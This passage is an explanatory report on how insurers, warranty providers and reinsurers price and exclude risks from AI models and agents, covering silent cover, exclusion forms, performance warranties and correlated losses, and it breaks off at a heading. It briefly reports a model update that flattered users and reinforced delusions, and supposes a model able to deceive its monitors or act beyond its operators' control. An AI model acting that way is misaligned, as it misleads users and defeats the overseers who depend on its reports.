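Accumulation is the factor with the least evidence behind it. Trout and colleagues offer no method for calculating it. They believe the risk is currently low, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly as more firms depend on the same few models. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model. An insurer that does this can lower its accumulation charge, but it also no longer loses money if the developer has overstated the model's reliability.

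Despite these problems, the scores should help insurers compare applicants. If a rival's agent fails 50 times in the same 10,000 tests, it is very likely the worse risk, even if nobody knows the right price for either one. Comparing applicants this way helps an insurer avoid attracting the worst customers. But to stay solvent, it also has to get the overall level of its prices roughly right, and for that it will need claims data.

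### Conditions, monitoring and the claim

After agreeing on a price, the insurer and the start-up have to agree on conditions. The policy might require the start-up to keep its certificate, repeat its tests every quarter and undergo a full audit every year. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A firm keeps its terms if it fixes its problems; otherwise it pays more or loses its cover at renewal. If the start-up lied about its certificate or let it lapse, the insurer has grounds to dispute a claim.

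How a policy defines a single claim can matter as much as its price. Suppose the agent gives 500 customers the same wrong advice and each loses $40,000. The start-up has to pay the first $25,000 of every claim, and the insurer pays at most $1 million per claim. If a court counts 500 claims, the insurer pays $15,000 on each, or $7.5 million in total. If it counts one claim of $20 million, the insurer pays $1 million. After September 11, 2001, insurers and policyholders had a similar dispute, with billions of dollars at stake, over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest settling such questions in the contract, for example by specifying whether false answers caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

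Between tests, the insurer mostly depends on the start-up to report changes. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to form partnerships with cloud companies and model developers later. Data from these partners could show an insurer which version of a model a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off the content filters, and how often its agent moves money or runs code. This evidence would not depend on the customer's honesty, but it would come from the developer, and the insurer would learn much more from it about how the customer uses the model than about the model itself.

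The final step is the claim. Suppose a bank sues the start-up because its agent promised thousands of customers refunds that the bank does not offer. The insurer's adjuster wants the agent's logs, including what the customers asked, which documents the agent looked up and what instructions the start-up gave it. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the adjuster also has to work out whether the model was at fault, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model alone. If it makes up the same refunds, the insurer may refuse to pay. The start-up could then try to recover the money from the model's developer, whose standard contract probably caps what it owes.

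The insurer now has a strong reason to investigate, but it relies heavily on the records that the start-up kept. Without logs, the adjuster has "little more than the policyholder's own narrative". A web page that misled the agent may also have changed since. The insurer and the start-up are on the same side against the bank, so their lawyers may discourage a thorough inquiry, since the bank could use its findings to prove negligence. Even when an investigation goes well, its findings can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the start-up may be using a different model.

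### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Few AI losses go through a process like this. Most would fall under ordinary business policies that never mention AI and so may have to pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent cover" made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer with silent cover has money at stake but no estimate of the risk. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

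Insurers have started to exclude AI from coverage. Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, code or other content. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote its own, much broader exclusion.

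| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
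| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

If a shop's chatbot falsely calls a customer a thief, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would each remove the cover. If it tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, CG 40 47 would remove the cover but CG 40 48 would not. Berkley's exclusion is broader than all three Verisk forms and applies even to a company's failure to notice that someone else used AI to make content. CSIS points out that the words "actual or alleged" could let Berkley invoke the exclusion whenever a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved.

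It is uncertain how many policies now contain such wording. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. But approval only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to use the one it had approved. In July the Verisk executive who helped write the three forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found most insurers' policies still silent on AI in September. An earlier prediction that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, made by a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, therefore now looks far too high.

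Counting exclusions may understate how much insurers are reducing AI cover. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers are also quietly narrowing cover at 2026 renewals by revising definitions and basic policy forms. Customers may not notice these revisions until they make a claim.

### Two readings of an exclusion

An insurer may exclude AI because it has studied the technology and thinks it dangerous, or because it did not want to do the work of estimating the risk. What insurers exclude, and what they say about it, should differ depending on the reason.

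An insurer that had estimated the risk would probably exclude the dangerous uses of AI and cover the safe ones. Berkley's wording makes no such distinction, so it would treat an agent that trades shares the same way as a tool that summarizes internal memos. The Verisk forms are narrower, but their definition also groups simple chatbots with agents that act on their own.

Exclusions for architects and engineers are the best evidence for the first reading. Leung and colleagues note that some of these exclusions cite Stanford research that found AI tools invented facts at rates from 20% to 88%. These insurers did look at numbers, but the numbers were error rates on legal questions, which don't directly show expected losses from building designs.

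The evidence on losses from AI is inconclusive so far. American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a low base, and many of them concern patents, copyright or privacy. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that claims had so far been "very limited" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). However, he was arguing against broad exclusions, and brokers earn money when insurers offer more cover. Liability claims can also take years to arrive.

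Insurers' own explanations mostly support the second reading. AIG predicted in its filing that claims would "likely increase over time" but didn't say by how much. The Verisk executive described exclusions as a way to give underwriters enough stability to accept a customer at all. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon offers a third explanation, that insurers could survive one very large AI loss but not thousands of losses at once from a single developer's mistake. An insurer with this worry may exclude AI even if it thinks such an event is unlikely, because it can't rule one out.

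For most of the market, an AI exclusion is better evidence that the insurer has no estimate of the risk than that it has a high one. A price for removing the exclusion would be more informative. If an insurer offered to restore the AI cover on a $10 million policy for $50,000 a year, outsiders could infer that it expected the cover to lose less than $50,000 in an average year. An executive at the reinsurer Munich Re expects many companies to want the option to buy the cover back.

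### Counting covered and excluded threats

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of what insurers say they cover. From public catalogs of AI security risks, they listed 55 threats, such as hallucination, deepfake fraud and attacks that hide instructions in a document. They compared these with 26 insurance items: 14 products or add-ons that cover AI, six ordinary types of policy that do not mention AI, and six kinds of exclusion.

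Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They could code coverage for a threat as affirmative, silent or excluded, or record that the insurer had taken no public position. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

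They found no position for 969 pairs. Of the other 461, they coded 243 (52.7%) as affirmative cover, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. Eight products affirmatively covered hallucination, and none affirmatively covered "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission.

The study's main limitation is that it codes public statements, not contracts. If a product page lists hallucinations as covered, the study codes the pair as affirmative, even if conditions in the contract would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their affirmative count an upper bound.

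The 52.7% also depends on which products the coders counted. More than half of the 26 items were included because they offer AI cover, and four of them, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes. A new policy with a handful of customers counts as much as standard cyber insurance. The coding may also understate exclusions. The coders recorded CG 40 47 and its companion forms as excluding only three threats, because they counted only what the public wording directly captures, but a court that read "arising out of" broadly could apply the forms to many more.

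Standard business insurance policies explicitly cover little AI risk, while a few specialists claim to cover a lot of it, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compares 14 categories of AI risk with eight standard types of business insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

No product in the study covered the accumulated claims that could arise across many insured firms if a model they all used went wrong. Nothing in the public materials showed that even a single firm's share of such a loss would be covered.

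### The developers' own insurance

All this gives insurers reasons to examine firms that use AI models. Whether any insurer has a reason to examine OpenAI or Anthropic depends mainly on what cover those companies buy for themselves.

Much of the specialist market doesn't serve frontier AI developers. At its launch, Testudo ruled out covering companies that develop generative AI or modify the underlying models, according to Independent Agent. Trout and colleagues mostly discuss firms that build on other companies' models, partly because there are too few frontier developers for an insurer to spread the risk among them.

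The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. This is the most concrete figure for a frontier developer. Kalinich said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported limit. CSIS describes the settlement as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance "didn't fully pay" for it, so insurers may have paid part of it.

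Besides warning about the insurance industry's capacity, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, a catastrophe could also exceed insurers' expertise, which more capital would not fix.

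Developers bear the rest themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive may have tax advantages, but its owner still bears any loss it keeps, so it gives no outsider a reason to check the owner's safety claims. A reinsurer that takes on some of the captive's risk does have a reason to check them.

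A $300 million limit is enough to justify a serious examination. If the yearly chance of a full loss were 4% instead of 2%, claims would average $12 million a year instead of $6 million, so an insurer could reasonably spend $1 million to find out which estimate was closer. But several insurers usually share a policy this large, and most of them may rely on the lead insurer's assessment. The insurers also have no financial reason to distinguish a $300 million loss from a $30 billion one, since they would pay the same for either.

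Directors' and officers' insurers may have the most direct interest in whether a developer's safety claims are true, because they typically help pay when investors sue a company's leaders over misleading statements, including those in a prospectus. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. The increase might partly reflect doubts about the company's safety claims, but any company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about a trillion dollars would pay more, because investors would have more to sue over.

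A developer can also avoid an insurer that asks too many questions. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. That is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported coverage limit, so Anthropic could pay for a loss as large as that limit itself. A start-up has less choice, because many business customers refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it is insured.

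## Performance warranties: paying when a model misses its target

A start-up that sells AI to a bank may have to convince the bank that its product works. It can promise in the contract to pay if the product misses a target, but the promise is worth little if the start-up has no money. With a performance warranty, an insurer or reinsurer covers the payment.

When a start-up sells a bank a fraud detector, the two first agree on a performance measure and a threshold. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, said a fraud tool might have to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions, and a property model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price.

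The warranty provider then tests the model on held-out data, meaning past cases with known outcomes that the start-up did not use in training. The provider needs real outcomes because models are often overconfident about their answers (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*).

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), by a team from the reinsurer Munich Re and Oxford, presents a cautious way to turn such tests into a failure rate. In the simplest version, the provider counts the held-out cases where the model was too far off, adds one, and divides by the total number of held-out cases plus one. If a model misjudges 20 of 999 batteries, the estimated failure rate is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. The paper proves that on average this estimate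 is no lower than the true rate, if new cases come from the same population as the test cases. When the mix of cases changes, the provider can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common, but only if the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.

Next the provider sets a price. The warranty usually covers only "errors above expectation", as Prosiegel calls them in *Insuring AI*, a Munich Re presentation for actuaries. The bank bears the cost of the expected errors, and the warranty pays for the excess.

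While the policy runs, the start-up locks in each prediction and later records what happened. Michael Berger, who led Munich Re's AI insurance team, told the research firm Emerj that the payment depends on how far the model falls short, partly to discourage customers from exaggerating failures. If a single error beyond the target triggered the full payment, a bank could collect it by relabeling one case. When the model misses its target, the bank sends proof to the start-up, which pays the bank and recovers the money from the insurer.

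Liability insurance requires a harmed party and usually a legal claim. Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, quotes a risk adviser who explains that under ordinary errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, the customer would have to sue the technology company to collect. A warranty can pay even if nobody was careless. But if a detector catches 98% of frauds, as promised, the warranty pays nothing, even if one of the missed frauds ruins the bank.

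### Munich Re, Mosaic and Armilla

Munich Re launched its AI cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018. It "found few takers" at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), but business later picked up. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes one version that backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers and another that pays a company when its own AI underperforms. A third covers discrimination lawsuits, so it is liability insurance rather than a warranty.

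In an interview for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther said most of the demand came from vendors, usually start-ups that customers did not yet trust. He compared the cover to a stamp of approval from TÜV SÜD, a German testing organization, except that Munich Re also pays if the stamp is wrong. One of Munich Re's customers estimates the health of electric-car batteries. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, the battery's owner receives eight times the fee.

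Another customer guarantees that its software will find 100% of faults in solar panels with no false alarms. At that threshold, every error is grounds for a claim. Bärnreuther said the price depends on where the threshold is set, so Munich Re can insure the guarantee without believing the software is perfect.

For generative AI, Munich Re wants a single specified task, clear limits on what users can ask, and an agreed definition of a hallucination. It also wants protection against changes to the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the vendor's product is built. If that model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the guarantee, change the threshold or adjust the fee. These precautions make the risk easier to price, but they also let the insurer limit its exposure when a developer's update makes the model worse, much like the exclusions for underlying models in liability policies.

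In February 2026 Mosaic began selling cover based on aiSure, with an initial capacity of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Mosaic's staff choose the customers, and Munich Re supplies the technical foundation. Mosaic requires historical data that compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, so a vendor with a new kind of product may not qualify.

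Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, sells a smaller warranty. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) set out its terms as of June 2024. The warranty would pay at most one year's cost of the model. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription, and testing cost another $10,000 to $20,000. If the model missed its target, the vendor first got time to fix it.

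For a model that costs $200,000 a year, the premium would be $6,000 to $10,000 and the warranty would pay at most $200,000. To make money on the premiums, the provider must expect to pay out less than 3% to 5% of that limit in an average year. On a first sale, the testing fee could be larger than the premium. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as other companies backing the warranty, so the firm that tests the model may bear only part of the loss if the test was wrong.

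American law gives vendors another reason to keep warranties small. A company needs a license to sell insurance, but a warranty may be exempt if it is incidental to the sale of a product. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) calls this a legal gray area and therefore advises vendors to keep the warranty's limit close to the product's price and to exclude events outside their control. Following this advice reduces the legal risk, but it also leaves the warrantor with less money at stake.

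### A fraud detector warranted at 95%

Suppose the start-up promises that its detector will classify at least 95% of the bank's next 10,000 cases correctly. The warranty pays $1,000 for each error beyond the 500 allowed. If the cases are independent, the chance of a payout depends on the detector's true accuracy as follows:

| True accuracy | Average number of errors | Chance of more than 500 errors |
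|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 550 | About 99% |
| 95% | 500 | About 49% |
| 95.5% | 450 | About 0.8% |
| 96% | 400 | Less than one in a million |

A model whose accuracy exactly equals the promised level will miss the target almost half the time by chance. Half a percentage point of spare accuracy nearly removes that risk. A vendor can therefore get a cheaper warranty by promising less accuracy than its model normally delivers. Michael von Gablenz, the current head of Munich Re's AI team, describes premiums as a "soft regulation" signal of model quality, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. But a premium is hard to interpret without the threshold, because a low premium may come from a good model or from a modest promise. Quotes for the same model at 95% and 96% thresholds would show much more about what the insurer believes.

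The insurer knows only the detector's test results, not its true accuracy. If the detector gets 1,910 of 2,000 held-out cases right, it scores 95.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to 96.4%. Allowing for that uncertainty, the chance of a payout is roughly one in six, instead of 0.8%. The same score on 50,000 cases would lower it to less than 2%.

So far we have assumed that the bank's new cases resemble the test cases. Suppose instead that criminals invent a new kind of fraud, which makes up 5% of the 10,000 cases, and the detector gets only 75% of those right. Its overall accuracy falls from 95.5% to about 94.5%, and a payout becomes almost certain. The average payment rises from less than $100 to about $52,000. Even a 10% chance of such a change would add more than $5,000 to the expected cost, far more than ordinary bad luck does. With enough test data, most of a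 fair price therefore reflects the insurer's judgment about how the world might change, which can draw little on the held-out data.

Munich Re had a similar problem with a model it had insured for detecting credit-card fraud, which treated short-term hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. When Covid lockdowns changed how people booked hotels, the model began to mistake honest customers for fraudsters. The vendor could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had what Bärnreuther called "several small losses". Statisticians call it concept drift when the same input comes to indicate a different outcome. It breaks the assumption behind the weighting that Singh and colleagues used. Munich Re protects itself in more practical ways, by selling policies for one year at a time and checking how quickly the vendor's team can update its model.

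The choice of measure also matters. If only 100 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a program that approves everything is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. The bank should ask for one promise about the share of frauds caught and another about false alarms. But a promise to catch 95% of frauds would be tested on only 100 cases. A detector with a true catch rate of 95.5% would miss that target about 30% of the time, which makes this promise more expensive to insure than a less useful one about overall accuracy.

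### Why the cover is so narrow

Among outside parties with money at stake, warranty providers have the closest match between what they measure and what they pay for. A liability insurer has to guess how many errors will lead to claims and what each will cost. In the fraud example, the warranty provider pays $1,000 for each excess error and has measured the error rate directly. With thousands of outcomes a year, it also finds out quickly whether its estimate was wrong.

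Few risks suit a performance warranty. Leung and colleagues list the classic conditions for insuring a risk, including that insurers can assess its probability and severity, losses are independent, and the largest possible loss has a limit. For a performance warranty, failures must also happen often enough to be counted. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the product as suited to "high frequency, low severity events". To test a promise that a chatbot helps build a weapon less than once in ten million conversations, a provider would need about 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure could also cost far more than any warranty would pay.

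Losses can also be correlated. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that models with similar designs or inputs tend to make errors on the same cases. Munich Re therefore caps the total cover it sells on fraud models.

Performance warranties mostly don't cover misuse. Armilla's 2024 terms excluded failures caused by cyberattacks, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool the model) and uses the vendor had not intended. *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, a more recent Armilla marketing page, gives the example of a bank's AI assistant whose warranty supports "resistance to jailbreaking" (jailbreaking is an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards). But a promise to resist 99% of a fixed set of known attacks would not cover new ones.

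The 2024 terms also excluded changes that the vendor made to the model, and use with data that were incomplete or misleading compared with the test data. The second exclusion could leave the customer with much of the risk from changing data, which was the largest cost in the fraud example, depending on how the provider reads it. Munich Re advertises broader cover, including for drift and changes in borrowers' behavior, for MKIII, whose model helps credit unions decide on loans. Armilla also lists MKIII as a warranty customer.

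Insurers and policyholders can disagree about what caused losses even when the losses are easy to count. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* describes cover for American mortgage lenders that pays if borrowers default more often than an AI model predicted, but only if the model's mistakes were the reason. Defaults caused by a recession aren't covered, so someone has to decide how many defaults to blame on the model. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes cover for a bank against mistakes by its property-valuation model that a human valuer would not have made. To settle a claim, the two sides would have to agree on what a human valuer would have said.

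Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is even further from what a warranty measures. A detector could classify 10,000 payments correctly even if its underlying model could deceive its monitors or help with a cyberattack. The warranty provider would owe nothing for either ability, so it has no financial reason to test for them.

### No public record of payouts

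Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this kind of cover already had a claims history, but he gave no figures. Munich Re has publicly described only the card-fraud losses, without giving amounts. None of Munich Re, Mosaic or Armilla has published the number of claims, the sums paid or a loss ratio for its warranties, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate their estimates have been.

Munich Re has sold this cover for about eight years, which suggests that the losses have been bearable. But a reinsurer of its size could absorb many bad $15 million policies, and the business may still be small. Bärnreuther said in October 2025 that his team was still examining each case. Payouts could also be low because the targets are easy to meet or the exclusions are strict. Claims equal to 5% of premiums would suggest that customers were mostly paying for the endorsement, while claims equal to 120% would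 mean that the provider had trusted the models too much.

The companies do publish claims about sales. Armilla's customers say in testimonials that its warranty helped them win over large buyers. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises vendors shorter sales cycles because buyers can skip long proof-of-concept (POC) trials: "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A buyer that takes this advice gives up its own test of the product. If the warranty pays back at most a year's subscription, the buyer could lose far more than that from a bad model.

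## Reinsurers and losses that strike many at once

A reinsurer can take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and pay the same share of its claims, or it can pay only when the insurer's losses from one event pass an agreed threshold.

Suppose 20 insurers have each sold $50 million of cover to businesses that rely on the same AI model. Each insurer could afford to pay $50 million, and none can see the others' customers. But a reinsurer that covers half of each insurer's losses could lose $500 million from one defect in the model, so it has a stronger commercial reason than any single insurer to ask which losses share a cause.

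### What correlation does to a large portfolio

An insurer with many independent policies can predict its total claims fairly well, because good luck on some policies offsets bad luck on others. Correlation weakens this effect. Let n be the number of policies and σ the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policies, where 0 means that their losses are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. The standard deviation of the total loss is then

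nσ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula comes from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then taking the square root.

If 10,000 policies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, expected losses are $100 million a year, however correlated the losses are. The standard deviation of the annual loss on one policy is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of total losses | As a share of expected losses |
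|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 10% |
| 0.001 | $33 million | 33% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.05 | $223 million | 223% |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to detect in claims data, more than triples the standard deviation. Selling more policies doesn't help much when losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, growing from 10,000 policies to a million cuts the standard deviation from 10% of expected losses to 1%, but at a correlation of 0.05 it stays above 220% however many policies the reinsurer adds.

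The same correlation can describe very different risks. Suppose a shared failure happens in one year out of 100, with losses of about $2.3 billion that year and $78 million in each of the others. The average annual loss would be $100 million and the correlation would be 0.05. Both figures would be the same if the failure happened in one year out of ten, with losses of about $770 million that year and $26 million in each of the others. A reinsurer would need about three times as much money to survive the bad year in the first case.

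The reinsurer may not be able to tell from past claims which case it faces. If the shared failure has a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years of claims will include no such failure. The reinsurer would then see average losses of $78 million and might conclude that it was charging too much.

### Three providers behind most AI systems

Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the 10,000 policyholders in the example followed that pattern, and the three providers had equal shares, about 2,700 would rely on each. If a defect at one provider then caused a $1 million loss for one in ten of its policyholders, those losses would total about $270 million, on top of the usual $100 million.

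A provider's deliberate change to a model can cause such a defect. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. Providers also retire models, which can change the risk at many businesses at once. Even a new model that works as intended can raise losses if it gives attackers new abilities.

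Trout and colleagues describe two things that limit the damage. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. But a backup helps most when a model stops working. If the model keeps running and nobody notices that its advice is bad, the developer has no reason to switch.

Spreading policies across providers only partly reduces a reinsurer's exposure to losses that strike together. Suppose it divides the 10,000 policies evenly among three providers, with a correlation of 0.05 between customers of the same provider and none between customers of different ones. The standard deviation falls from $223 million to about $129 million, which is still 13 times the figure for independent policies.

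That calculation also assumes that rival models never fail together. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) cites a warning by researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even among clients with different providers. Li, Sarna and Lin found that similar models tend to make errors on the same cases. Some attacks also work against many providers' models. Agents from different companies often connect to their tools through the same software protocol, so a flaw in it could affect all of them.

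Some shared causes of loss have little to do with the models. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A single court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for mistakes that previously cost them nothing. Agents from different companies could also set each other off, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among groups of agents.

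Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many AI systems, but none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the speed of AI development reduces this risk, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which leaves less time for claims from a hidden flaw to accumulate. That speed also makes last year's evidence about shared weaknesses less useful.

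### Why insurers do not sell cover for the accumulated loss

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the accumulated claims from a shared model's failure. They explain the gap by testing the risk against six conditions of insurability.

| Condition | Does the failure of a shared model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Losses occur by chance | Yes, since policyholders do not choose when a model fails |
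| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Partly, because providers publish incident reports but serious failures are rare |
| Losses are independent | No, because every user of the model faces the failure at once |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | No, because the number of users is large and growing |
| Customers can afford a premium that covers the risk | No |
| Policyholders do not cause the loss deliberately or through moral hazard | Mostly yes, because they do not control the provider |

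Every insurance policy has a limit, so 10,000 policies of $1 million each cannot cost insurers more than $10 billion, plus legal costs if the policies cover those separately. Reinsurers can also cap their total payments, which limits their losses even if the damage to society has no practical limit.

The price problem is harder to avoid. If losses reach $2.3 billion in one year out of 100, the reinsurer needs about $2.2 billion beyond the $100 million it collects for expected claims. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, total premiums have to rise by about $220 million, and the average policy would cost roughly $30,000. With independent losses, the reinsurer would need a much smaller reserve, and the same policy would cost a little over $10,000. A business whose own chance of a loss is 1% in both cases may well refuse to pay three times as much.

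Reinsurers cover hurricanes even though one storm can cause many losses at once. They can measure a storm's strength and balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, which have separate causes. AI model failures have no accepted scale of severity, and businesses in Florida and Japan may use the same model, so one failure could cause losses in both places.

The developer's role also makes moral hazard look worse. The developer could do most to prevent the failure, but its customers hold the policies and pay the premiums. A higher premium therefore gives the developer a reason to be careful only if those customers demand a safer model or switch to a competitor.

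### How reinsurers and modelers estimate accumulation

The simplest method is to add up exposure. For each possible shared cause, a reinsurer lists the policies the cause could affect and totals their limits. This gives the most the reinsurer could lose from that cause, but not how likely the loss is.

A scenario goes further by describing a particular event and estimating its cost. For example, one provider's model might approve fraudulent payments for two days. The reinsurer estimates how many policyholders use the model for payments, how many would lose money, and which policies would pay. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include a loss so large that there is only a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 chance of a worse one in any year. They also want each scenario to show how losses would pass from insurers to reinsurers and how much capital those losses would use up.

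Catastrophe models combine thousands of such events. For hurricanes, a modeling company simulates many years of storms, estimates how each would damage the insured buildings, and applies the terms of each policy. The results show how often losses should exceed a given amount. A model of AI failures could do the same arithmetic, but its results would depend heavily on guesses about frequency. In the example with a $2.3 billion bad year, the shared failure adds about $22 million to average yearly losses if its chance is 1% and about $67 million if its chance is 3%, and no record of past failures is long enough to show which chance is right.

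CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, published a framework for AI catastrophes in 2026. It is a grid of six families of AI events and eleven types of policy, and insurers are supposed to mark each combination as covered, silent or excluded. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that CyberCube left all 66 squares blank because the answers depend on each insurer's policies. The grid is a sensible way to find silent cover, but a reinsurer can't calculate its exposure until the insurers it covers have filled in theirs.

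It would also need to know which policyholders depend on which model. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same providers, cloud companies, tools or data sources. Even the policyholders may not know. A shop that rents a customer-service chatbot may never learn which company's model the chatbot uses, or that its supplier has switched models.

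Silent cover makes the problem worse, because it gives the insurer no reason to record any of this. Insurers had the same difficulty with cyberattacks. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered such attacks, and the changes took several years. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* suggests that this approach will probably work less well for AI, which is harder to separate from ordinary business. Liability insurers are also competing harder for customers, which makes them reluctant to add exclusions that a rival might leave out.

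### What reinsurers say about data centers and AI

Reinsurers are having trouble adding up their exposure even to data center buildings. In Intelligent Insurer's *Why reinsurers may be underestimating their data centre exposure* (September 2026), Luke Wedmore of the insurer and reinsurer MS Amlin says new AI data centers are so valuable that each insurer has to commit the most it will risk on any one site. If MS Amlin reinsures several of those insurers, he says, "we're suddenly exposed to this aggregation risk as a reinsurer."

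In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging property, disrupting power and causing cloud outages that affected banks and payment systems. Antonin de Benoist of Allphins, which sells software for tracking exposure, identified possible claims under property, political risk, energy, casualty and cyber policies. He explained that property insurers record the building, while cyber and casualty insurers record the customer's name. A reinsurer that receives both lists may not realize that they refer to the same site. De Benoist's company profits from this concern, but the mismatch is real. An AI model is even harder to trace, because it has no physical location and customers can change it without telling anyone.

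Reinsurers want some of the AI business but worry about many losses at once. Swiss Re calls data centers the biggest new growth opportunity for reinsurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Data centres biggest new growth opportunity for reinsurance*. Munich Re sells performance guarantees for AI. Leung and colleagues infer from its public materials that it limits its exposure by capping each guarantee, charging more as use grows, and collecting regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early. None of these positions includes an estimate of how likely a shared model failure is.

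A reinsurer can also protect itself without making that estimate. Leung and colleagues describe two main options. The reinsurer can treat the failure of a shared model like a named storm and limit what it will pay for each one, or it can exclude such failures and make insurers buy separate cover. The reinsurer still has some reason to study the risk if it sets a limit, but not if it excludes the failures. If no one sells the separate cover, insurers will probably pass the exclusion on to their customers.

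### The PHP flaws of October 2026

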